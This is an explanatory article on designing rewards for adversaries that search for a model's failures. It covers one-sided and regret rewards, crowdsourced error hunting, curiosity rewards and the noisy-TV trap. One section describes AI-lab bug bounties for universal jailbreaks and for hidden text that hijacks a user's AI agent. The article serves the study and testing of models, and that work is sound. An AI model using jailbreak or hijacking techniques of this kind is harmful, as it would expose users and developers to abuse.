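# Reward design for adversarial agents that look for a model's weaknesses

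## The model, the adversary and the reward

In machine learning, an adversary is an agent tasked with finding cases that another model gets wrong. The agent is usually a program, though researchers have also paid people to do this. Developers use adversaries to test finished systems and to produce hard training cases for systems still learning.

The adversary chooses a case, and the *target model*, the model whose weaknesses the adversary seeks, makes a prediction. The outcome of that case then determines the reward, a number that the adversary is trained to maximize. The reward formula matters because the adversary finds whatever the formula rewards, which can differ from what the designers intended.

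Some target models output explicit predictions. A classifier may assign a probability of 0.97 to the label "dog", or a simulator may draw the next frame of a video game. In other cases, the prediction is implicit in the model's behaviour. For example, a driving program that enters a bend at full speed acts as if the car will hold the road. A designer can reward the adversary for *prediction error*, the size of the gap between what the target model predicted and what happened, only when the target model outputs a number to compare with the outcome. When the target model only acts, the designer has to reward something visible in the outcome itself, such as a crash.

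### Reinforcement learning in brief

Many adversaries are trained with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard set-up, in which an agent takes an action, its environment responds with an observation, and the agent chooses the next action. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps its situation to an action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards. For an adversary, an action might be placing a wall in a maze, and the reward arrives after the target model has tried to get through.

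A *value function* gives the total reward that an agent following a certain policy can expect from a given situation. In symbols, V(s) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … | start in s], where E is the average over all random outcomes. Agents usually have to learn an estimate of this function. Both the target model and the adversary can have value functions. If the only reward in a maze is 1 for reaching the exit, the target model's value estimate at the entrance is its predicted chance of getting out, and an adversary can earn its reward by proving that estimate wrong. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that for an adversary that earns 1 per failure, the value of a starting condition is the probability that the target model fails from there.

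An adversary that only maximises reward may drift into bizarre behaviour. One common restraint is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the agent's policy departs from a reference policy, usually a sensible one from before training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The agent then maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each action by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy chooses some action 1% of the time, and that this action earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The trained policy chooses it about 7% of the time with β = 0.5 and more than 99% of the time with β = 0.1.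 However small β is, the trained policy never chooses an action that the reference policy never takes, so the penalty also limits what the adversary can discover.

### A worked example

A target model predicts that it will solve a maze with probability v = 0.9, but it fails. The outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so here y = 0. The absolute error |y − v| is 0.9, and the signed error y − v is −0.9.

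A *one-sided reward* counts prediction error in only one direction. If it counts outcomes higher than predicted, the formula is max(0, y − v), and the adversary that chose this maze receives 0. If it counts outcomes lower than predicted, the formula is max(0, v − y), and the adversary receives 0.9. A *failure reward* does not depend on the prediction and is 1 whenever the target model fails, as it does here.

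Two more mazes show how much these rewards can differ. The target model predicts a 0.2 chance of solving maze B, and solves it. Maze C has no exit, and the target model correctly predicts a chance of 0 and fails to solve it.

| | Prediction | Outcome | Absolute error | Signed error | Reward for "higher than predicted" | Reward for "lower than predicted" | Failure reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
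| Maze A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Maze B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze C (no exit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The absolute error is always the sum of the two one-sided rewards. An adversary that earns it has nearly as much reason to offer maze B as maze A, although the two reveal opposite faults. The failure reward treats maze C, which nobody could solve, exactly like maze A. (Regret, the best result attainable on a case minus the result the target model achieved, would pay nothing for maze C.)

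One failure does not prove the prediction wrong. If the predicted and true success rates are both 0.9, the target model still fails about one run in ten, and the adversary receives a reward of 0.9 each time even though the prediction was correct. Averaging many runs of the same maze before comparing them with the prediction removes most of this error. The adversary then receives almost nothing if the true rate is 0.9, and about 0.4 if it is 0.5.

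### What it means to beat the prediction

Researchers sometimes describe an adversary as looking for cases that beat the target model's prediction. This could mean that the target model does better than predicted, so the prediction was an underestimate (maze B), or that it does worse, so the prediction was overconfident (maze A). An adversary rewarded for finding errors in one direction has no incentive to report errors in the other. Under the "higher than predicted" reward, the adversary earns zero for maze A, the same as for a maze that the target model predicted perfectly.

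*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) builds on a method that stores randomly generated mazes and racing tracks and returns the most instructive ones to the agent in training. The original method ranked levels by the absolute gap between the agent's returns and its value estimates. Jiang and colleagues argued that this may train the value function quickly but can bias the agent, in the long run, towards policies with highly variable results. One of their replacements, "positive value loss", counts only returns above the prediction. At each step, it sums the prediction errors from that step onward, giving more distant ones less weight, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. It then averages these totals over the episode. They meant the score to approximate regret, but it may be a poor approximation, since *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) cites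 a 2024 finding by Rutherford and colleagues that the score tracks the agent's success rate instead.

Rewarding errors in the opposite direction makes sense when overconfidence is the danger, and one field trial paid people for finding a classifier's confident errors. Which direction counts as overconfident depends on what the number measures. If it measures something bad, the worrying error is a prediction that is too low. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of queries to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set is to draw a harmful answer from a language model. It singles out underestimates as the safety problem because they give developers false reassurance. Its main method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts and a simpler statistical baseline did so in 72%, a difference that absolute errors alone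 would not show.

### Two senses of "asymmetric"

The literature calls some of these schemes asymmetric, and the word has two meanings. It can mean that only errors in one direction earn a reward, as in the one-sided rewards above. It can also mean that the two players' rewards are not opposites, as they would be in a zero-sum game such as chess, where a reward of r for one player means −r for the other.

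Both kinds of asymmetry appear in the scheme that Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced. Two policies, which they named Alice and Bob, take turns controlling one simulated body. Alice performs some actions and stops. Bob must then undo them or, where the environment allows a reset, reach the same end state from the same start. If Alice needs t_A steps and Bob needs t_B, the rewards are

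- Bob: −γ·t_B
- Alice: γ·max(0, t_B − t_A)

with γ a constant that sets the scale. Take γ = 1. If Alice needs 5 steps and Bob 12, Alice earns 7 and Bob earns −12, so the game is not zero-sum. If Bob needs only 4 steps, Alice earns 0 and not −1, so the reward is one-sided as well.

If Alice's reward were simply t_B, the negative of Bob's, Alice could collect 30 by setting a 30-step task that Bob already completes in 30 steps, even though the task exposes no weakness. The actual formula subtracts t_A from t_B, so this task earns nothing. The subtraction also keeps tasks short. When Bob fails, the scheme sets t_B to the time limit minus t_A, so with a limit of 80 steps, a failed 5-step task earns Alice 70 and a failed 30-step task earns only 20. Alice does best by finding the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet complete. These tasks are unlikely to be impossible, since Alice has just carried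 out the actions.

### Why random testing misses rare failures

A developer could test the target model on randomly drawn cases instead of using an adversary. This works well for common failures, but rare ones take many cases to find. If a model fails with probability ε per case, the chance that n random cases contain no failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn), so getting that chance below 5% takes about 3/ε cases. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that will accept no more than one crash per 100 million miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car meets the standard.

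They found the same problem in simulation. One of their agents controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing, and in the median case it fell once in 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester would have to run more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's training had used. Their adversary learned to predict failure from records of earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. It drew a batch of starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. In the median case it needed 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing on the humanoid task, and 198 times fewer on a simulated driving task where a failure meant hitting a wall. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the gain depends on the early versions failing in ways related to the final one. A weakness that develops only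 late in training would not appear in the records.

Rare failures matter more as a model is used more. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed language models process billions a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably measuring a behaviour with probability 1 in 100,000 may take around a million random samples. They report 2.5 billion daily messages for ChatGPT, a volume at which a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

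### Measuring a fixed model and training a changing one

When the target model is fixed, the adversary is a tool for measuring it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three things a tester may want to find: a failure, the most likely failure, or the probability of failure. Rewarding the adversary only for causing a failure suits only the first. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) observes that automated attacks on language models show where and how a model fails but not how probable the failures are, because the attacker's inputs don't follow the normal mix. An adversary could therefore succeed in all of a hundred attempts against a model that almost never fails in normal use.

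Testers can recover the probability by weighting each failure. If the adversary draws a type of case 50 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure on it counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the adversary never rules out a case on which the model might fail. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid agent's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. This 34-fold reduction is far smaller than the reduction for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover all the ways in which the agent falls, while a search can stop at the first fall.

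When the target model is still learning, the failures the adversary finds become training data, so a failure is now useful only if the target model can improve by training on it. Maze C, which has no exit, is useless for this. In *PROWL* (2026), the adversary's reward is the prediction error of a learned simulator, so the same behaviour earns less once the simulator has learned to predict it. A falling reward may therefore mean that the target model has improved or that the adversary has got worse, and the reward curve alone is not enough to tell which. Sukhbaatar and colleagues give an idealised argument about where such a process could end. In a finite, deterministic environment, if training reaches a point where neither player can improve alone, Bob takes the fastest route in every task and Alice earns zero. Real training runs are not guaranteed to reach that point.

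Evidence on the effects of these rewards comes from several kinds of work. The field trial shows what participants do when their pay depends on a classifier's confident errors. Theoretical papers derive what an agent will look for when it is rewarded for prediction error or regret. Controlled experiments compare rewards in small simulated tasks where the experimenter knows the best possible result. Larger experiments test adversaries against learned simulators, language models, and models that grade answers; in some of these, language models set tasks for one another. Researchers have also searched for failures in finished systems, including aircraft collision-avoidance software and Go programs.

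## A field trial that paid people for a classifier's confident errors

Advertisers do not want their ads to appear beside hate speech or pornography, so some firms use classifiers to screen web pages. Such a classifier's failures are hard to find. When a bank's software misses a fraud, the customer eventually complains, but usually nobody reports a page of hate speech that a classifier has passed as harmless. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a system that paid members of the public to find such pages. The *Journal of Data and Information Quality* published a version of the paper in 2015.

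For an advertiser, the serious error is missing hate speech. Checking random pages for such errors would have taken far too long, because fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier errs on 5% of harmless pages and 5% of hateful ones, an inspector who reads 20,000 random pages will find about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged and only about one hateful page wrongly passed.

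### Known and unknown unknowns

A classifier's confidence scores give developers an easy way to look for errors. In active learning, they ask people to label the cases on which the classifier is least certain, then retrain it on those labels. Attenberg and colleagues call the errors among these cases *known unknowns*, because the low confidence gives warning of them. An *unknown unknown* is an error that the classifier makes with high confidence. Active learning tends to miss these errors because it selects cases with low confidence.

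*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour alone and label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Test pictures from the same collection would not reveal the fault. Ipeirotis told the NYU Center for Data Science that most performance measures suffer from the "closed world" assumption that the available data represent the whole world.

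*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, a workshop talk by Ipeirotis (2011), describes an earlier scheme in which he asked workers to find example pages for training a classifier. The workers had no incentive to look for anything new, and after a while they sent in pages much like those already collected. The classifier did very well in tests but then failed, with high confidence, on pages unlike those in its training set.

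### How the payment changed

Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for small tasks, and revised the task three times. At first, a worker earned 1 cent for every five web addresses submitted, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had got wrong. Trusted judges labelled each page, and the worker earned the bonus if the judges' label differed from the classifier's. The researchers recruited the judges separately to make the system harder to game. Judging took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers had little idea whether they were doing well.

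In the second version, the system classified each page immediately and showed the worker the result. Workers who thought the classifier was wrong could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once the judges agreed. This removed part of the delay but brought in the wrong errors, because workers found it much easier to locate harmless pages that the classifier had flagged than hate speech that it had missed, and the bonus was the same for both. Cheating was also common. Some workers submitted random pages and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong.

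A submission by itself earned a fifth of a cent. If the judges mistakenly accepted only 2% of false claims, each false claim would earn another cent on average, for no more work than pasting in an address.

If the judges are paid workers, their work needs checking too. In his talk, Ipeirotis considered a set of websites of which 85% were suitable for a general audience. A worker who gave every site that label without looking would be wrong 15% of the time, while an honest worker who misjudged 20% of the sites in each category would have a higher error rate. He proposed scoring workers by how much their labels narrow down the true answer, so that someone who always gives the same label scores zero.

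The third version of Beat the Machine split the work into two tasks. One asked only for offensive pages that the classifier had labelled harmless, and the other only for harmless pages that it had flagged. Workers on the first task could no longer earn a bonus for the easy errors. The system could also immediately reject a page that the classifier had clearly labelled offensive, which stopped one common false claim.

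The last revision tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. An error made with close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one made at 75% earned proportionally less. Workers also received a small bonus for pages that the classifier classified correctly but with low confidence, such as a page of hate speech that it rated 60% likely to be hate speech.

Attenberg and colleagues describe the reward as proportional to the size of the classifier's error. For the task of finding missed hate speech, this suggests paying 50 × (1 − v) cents for each page that the judges confirm contains hate speech, where v is the classifier's predicted probability that it does. A page with v = 0 would earn 50 cents, one with v = 0.25 would earn 37.5 cents, and the page with v = 0.6 would earn 20 cents even though the classifier had labelled it correctly. The scheme had moved from a failure reward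 to the one-sided reward for outcomes higher than predicted.

Under this formula, a fully confident error pays only twice as much as a borderline one (v = 0.5), which pays 25 cents. A worker who needs three times as long to find a confident error would earn more by collecting borderline ones. Letting workers bet against the classifier at its own odds would give them a much stronger incentive to find confident errors, because the payout would grow without limit as the classifier's confidence approached 100%.

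### What the workers found

The researchers tried the final design on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with stratified random sampling, the usual method of quality control, which divides the confidence scores into bands of equal width and draws the same number of pages from each band. Low-confidence pages, where errors are common, therefore make up a larger share of the sample than of the web.

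| | Errors among pages from stratified sampling | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These percentages understate the workers' advantage in one respect. Attenberg and colleagues point out that a tester could raise the figure for stratified sampling by drawing more low-confidence pages, but the extra errors would all be known unknowns. About a quarter of the errors that the workers found, or roughly one in 15 of all their submissions, were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors from stratified sampling lay near the boundary between the two labels.

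The comparison also favors the workers because it counts errors per page judged and leaves out the time they spent searching. Workers saw the classifier's label for a page before submitting it, so they could discard any number of unpromising pages without lowering their score. The percentages therefore do not show whether the method finds more errors per dollar or per hour.

### Isolated errors or systematic ones

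Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the confident errors were unrelated oddities or came from a few subjects that the classifier had never learned to handle. They trained a new model to tell offensive pages from harmless ones, using only the workers' finds, and tested it on finds they had held back. The new model did well, which suggests that many of the errors followed a pattern, since learning from some unrelated errors would not have helped with the rest. A model they built in the same way from the stratified sample did less well, presumably because those pages were ambiguous. Each model also did poorly on the other's pages, so the two methods were finding different kinds of error.

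Some of this regularity may have come from the workers. Ipeirotis reported that once people had found a weakness, they kept probing it, and he gave multilingual pornography as an example. (Trained agents show a similar narrowing, called diversity loss.) A large batch of such pages would be easy to learn from and would be good evidence of one systematic weakness, but the developer would learn little from it about how many others there were.

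Ipeirotis's talk set out a payment rule to deal with this. People would earn the most for confident errors that the researchers could not have anticipated, a medium amount for confident errors in areas where the researchers already knew the classifier was weak, and little for cases where the classifier was uncertain. The same page would therefore earn less once the researchers had learned about similar pages.

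Attenberg and colleagues warned that retraining the classifier on the errors, the obvious next step, could go badly wrong. They compared it to fitting a straight line to data while giving extra weight to the outliers, which can pull the line away from all the other points. But they left the matter open, because boosting, a well-established method that gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong, often works very well. Their own attempt seems to have failed, since Ipeirotis said in his talk that they could not incorporate the errors into the existing classifier without degrading its performance. The errors were still useful for showing where the classifier was likely to be wrong.

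### What a field trial can measure

A trial like this is good evidence of how people respond to pay. Workers flooded the system with harmless pages and disputed correct labels, without being told to, because it paid, and the designers found this out only by running the scheme. The trial is weaker evidence of how much each revision helped, because the researchers changed the design in sequence, without running the versions side by side, and published error rates only for the last one.

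The trial also cannot show how common the errors are. The 27% for hate speech is a share of the pages that workers chose to submit, and it would change if they searched in different places. The weighting that corrects for this with an automated adversary requires knowing how likely the adversary was to draw each case, which nobody knows for a person browsing the web. Ipeirotis listed measuring prevalence as future work. He suggested using each page the classifier got wrong as a search query to see how many similar pages existed, and paying more for widespread errors.

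### Later trials with different tasks

Later researchers mostly changed the task. Lakkaraju and colleagues replaced volunteers searching the web with an algorithm that picks cases from a fixed collection. It considers only cases that the classifier labelled with high confidence, and asks a human for the true label. Each query scores 1 if it reveals an error and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for the labeller's time. The algorithm groups similar cases and directs more of its queries to groups that have already produced errors, while still trying the others.

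Since every error scores 1, fifty nearly identical errors score the same as fifty different ones. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) objected that valuing each error independently gives an incomplete understanding of the classifier's limits, and argued for judging the whole set of errors together. Ipeirotis had much the same problem with workers who went back to a known weakness.

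Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined the algorithm with human invention. They first derived simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions. For film reviews, a rule might be that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A Mechanical Turk worker then saw a review that fitted the rule. If the review was negative, the worker reported the error. If it was positive, the worker tried to rewrite it so that it became negative but still fitted the rule. A worker who couldn't do this rejected the task.

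Vandenhof and Law scored each query much as Lakkaraju and colleagues did, with 1 for a confident error and a deduction for the cost of the worker's action. On three collections of text, their method's total score was 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than the earlier algorithm's. Showing workers the rule made a large difference on two of the collections, but not on the film reviews, where the rules described the classifier's behaviour rather poorly. An elaborate procedure for choosing which rule to show next made little difference. The size of these gains should be interpreted with caution, because the experimenters had deliberately removed part of the training data to make sure there were blind spots to find.

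Google's CATS4ML challenge, which ran until April 2021, applied the idea to images. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) explains that participants, working from a list of 24 labels, searched an existing public collection for pictures that image classifiers would mislabel. They scored points when human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave to a label. Averaging makes it less rewarding to find a quirk of one model. The organisers wanted unaltered photographs that people could reliably interpret, so participants could not win with artificial patterns that fool a classifier but seldom occur in ordinary use.

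### Bounties at AI laboratories

AI laboratories now offer much larger sums to people who find faults in their systems. Several of the bounties are for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that reliably get a language model to break its rules on any question. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited researchers to attack a safety system before its release, for up to $25,000 per verified universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which has no closing date, raised the maximum to $35,000 for each novel one. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers to a set of harmful biology questions are.

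OpenAI reserved its main prizes for whoever came first. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize and cut the questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. In all three, OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion.

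These rules pay for breadth, whereas Beat the Machine paid for each page separately, so workers could exploit the same weakness many times. The rules also limit payment for repeats, but in different ways. Under a first-past-the-post rule, a team that comes second with an entirely different technique can receive only a discretionary award. Anthropic's rule would pay that team if Anthropic accepted the technique as new.

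Grading is harder for language models than it was for web pages. The web-page classifier's confidence determined how much each error was worth, but a language model's harmful answer comes with no such number. Anthropic therefore uses an internal rubric and makes the decision itself. When it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no agreed-upon framework" for describing how serious a jailbreak is.

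Bounties also vary in what they count as a fault. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). A hijack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, including those that only produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. Google's bounty also excludes jailbreaks. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report harmful content through the feedback button in the product, which records the model version and context that Google's engineers need. Google pays up to $30,000 for the faults it does accept (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*). By November 2026, an exceptional critical finding in OpenAI's bug bounty could earn more than three times OpenAI's top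 prize for a biological jailbreak, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

The 50% rule makes reports easier to verify, but it removes the incentive to look for less reliable attacks. An attack that works one time in ten does not qualify, yet someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the threshold on similar grounds and suggests that a single reproducible case might be enough.

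The essay also reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six findings, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but acknowledged that too few people might know about the programme or that OpenAI might be interpreting its rules narrowly. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why.

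## Theory: what paying for prediction error makes an agent look for

Beat the Machine paid people for web pages, and paid more when the classifier's confidence was further from the truth. In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a similar reward for software, to make learning agents explore. In his scheme, the target model is a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The adversary is the *controller*, a second network that chooses the actions. The world model trains to reduce its prediction errors, and the controller's reward is the size of those errors. The two therefore play a zero-sum game, as Schmidhuber (2020) explains in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*.

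Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar room finds a switch. Its world model gives a 0.5 chance that pressing the switch will turn on a lamp. The robot presses it, and the lamp comes on. The controller's reward is the squared error, (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so it has a reason to press again. But each press also trains the world model. Once the model predicts the lamp with probability 0.99, the reward falls to 0.0001. Anything untried in the room now gives a larger reward, so the controller moves on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the controller as getting "bored".

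The scheme can work well without any other reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested it in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. They hid the score from the agents, who still outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the researchers encoded the images. Many agents learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which the world model could already predict. When both players in the tennis game Pong earned this reward, they learned to prolong the rallies, eventually for so long that the game software malfunctioned.

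### Why a fair coin never stops paying

Suppose the lamp is replaced with a machine that tosses a coin. The first press again gives a reward of 0.25, so the controller cannot tell the two devices apart until it has had some training.

Let the outcome y be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the world model has learned p exactly. No better prediction is possible. The squared error is (1 − p)² when y = 1 and p² when y = 0, so on average it is

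p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p).

The one-sided reward max(0, y − p) is 1 − p when y = 1 and zero otherwise. Its average is

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − p).

The reward for outcomes lower than predicted has the same average, so changing direction does not help. A fair coin pays 0.25 per toss for ever, the most that any perfectly predicted yes/no event can pay. (The same expression, under the name learnability, is a reward that some designers choose on purpose when p is a model's chance of solving a task, since practice can raise that chance.)

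If an event has probability p and the model predicts v, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − v)². Only the second term measures a fault in the model, and the first can be much larger. If an event happens 10% of the time and the model gives it a 1% chance, the average squared error is 0.098, of which 0.09 is *irreducible noise*, randomness that no model could predict. An adversary rewarded for squared error would earn about two and a half times as much from a fair coin, even if the model correctly gave heads a 50% chance, as from this tenfold underestimate.

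Averaging repeated runs helps, as with the mazes. Averaging over 100 fair tosses cuts the one-sided reward from 0.25 to about 0.02. This is only practical if the adversary can return to exactly the same case many times, which an agent moving through a building usually can't do.

Schmidhuber (2005) wrote in a review, *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, that the 1990 scheme had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a world model with high error would improve. Randomness is only one reason it might not. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, random outcomes, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first makes the error a useful guide to exploration. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised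 Exploration via Disagreement*, give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys' motion isn't inherently random, but predicting where each key will land is so hard that the robot could keep playing with them indefinitely.

The random part of the problem disappears when every case has a fixed answer. Schmidhuber's 2020 review treats generative adversarial networks as a special case of his scheme. In these, one network produces outputs such as images, and another judges whether each output belongs to a given set. He notes that they avoid the noise problem because the correct answer for a given image never changes. Beat the Machine also largely avoided it as long as its judges agreed. But if judges split evenly over an ambiguous page, its label is effectively random, and a worker could profit from submitting such pages.

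### The noisy television

The usual illustration of the flaw is a television showing static, which would hold an error-seeking agent's attention forever. Murphy also calls this a stochastic trap. Burda and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found the goal, while agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

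Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen this problem in their video games. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) later found it in an ordinary game, Bank Heist, where the player robs banks and nobody can predict where the next one will appear. This randomness stopped the progress of an agent rewarded for prediction error. They also built a small maze in which one action filled the agent's view with random pixels, and the agent chose that action endlessly.

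One early remedy was to predict only those features of the scene that the agent's actions affect, which excludes a television playing by itself. But Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* that this remedy fails if the agent has a remote control, because the noise then depends on its actions.

Random network distillation changes the prediction task. The agent feeds each observation into a fixed network with random weights, and a second network learns to predict the output. The output for a given observation never varies, so in principle all the error is reducible. But every screen of static is a new observation, and Jarrett and colleagues found that this method also did badly in the maze where the agent could summon random pixels.

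### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's own fix, from 1991, was to reward *learning progress*, the amount by which the world model's error falls after training. The controller gets reward from the lamp switch as the model's average error on it drops from 0.25 towards zero. It gets none from the coin, because the average error there stays at 0.25. The total reward for a situation can never exceed the world model's initial error on it, provided that any increase in error is subtracted from the controller's reward.

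Schmidhuber's implementation added a third network that estimated how reliable the world model was in each situation. The controller gained reward when this estimate rose and lost reward when it fell. He tested the system in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The world model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. The test did not include a comparison with the 1990 reward, so it does not show how much the repair to that reward contributed.

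A designer who rewards progress needs to measure it on fresh cases of the same kind. Suppose a model predicts coin tosses by moving its prediction a tenth of the way towards each outcome it sees. Its error on the toss it has just trained on always falls, even though it has learned nothing about the next one. A designer who measured progress on that same toss would give a reward of about 0.05 per toss forever.

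*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards improvement in the world model's predictions. A second network learns to predict how large the previous version's error would have been. The reward is this predicted error minus the current version's actual error on a new observation, both on a logarithmic scale. On pure noise, the reward averages zero.

*Information gain* measures the change in the model's beliefs instead of the change in its error. Schmidhuber's 2020 review describes a 1995 system whose reward was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's estimated probabilities before and after each observation. Suppose a model estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). The first head moves the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and the divergence of the new estimate from the old is 0.057 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One fair toss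 carries 0.69 nats.) After 50 heads and 50 tails, another head moves the estimate by less than half a percentage point and gives a reward of about 0.00005 nats, whereas a reward based on squared error would still be 0.25.

Information gain takes a lot of computation to calculate for large models, since the usual method needs a probability distribution over everything the model might believe. Hou and colleagues offer their progress reward as a substitute that takes less computation, and call it a "monotone indicator" of information gain. Their theorem shows only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that, under certain assumptions, one is zero exactly when the other is. This is weaker than monotonicity, because a case with a higher reward may not have a higher information gain.

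Both rewards depend on the target model continuing to learn. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to an event whose true probability is 0.3. If nobody retrains the model, it makes no progress and gains no information, so the adversary gets no reward for finding a real fault. A tester could train a copy of the model and reward the adversary for the copy's progress, but the adversary would still get no reward for finding faults that the model can't unlearn.

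### Disagreement within an ensemble

Pathak and colleagues trained five world models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The agent's reward was the variance of the models' predictions. Suppose three models give a coin a 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 chance of landing heads. The variance is 0.06. After many tosses, they might predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and the variance would be less than 0.0001. Disagreement fades as all the models learn the average outcome, but prediction error stays high because each toss differs from that average.

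One experiment compared the two rewards on images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a randomly chosen digit from 2 to 9. The reward for prediction error remained higher for the 1s, but the reward for disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a version of the television maze, agents using the two rewards performed similarly without the television, but the agent rewarded for disagreement did better with it.

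The reward does not depend on the outcome, so it can be calculated before the agent acts, but it is unsuitable for finding errors that all the models share. Five classifiers that have seen only black dogs may all label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. Because they agree, the adversary gets no reward for finding the kind of unknown unknown that Beat the Machine paid for. Jarrett and colleagues also warn that, in practice, the models in an ensemble often converge on the same outputs too early.

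### Removing the noise in hindsight

The repair proposed by Jarrett and colleagues rewards the agent only for what remains unexplained once the outcome is known. They illustrate it with a bet on a die. A player who knows the rules, bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can explain it afterwards because the die must have shown another number. Further bets would teach this player nothing. A player who did not know the rules could not explain the result even after seeing the die, and could learn from playing again.

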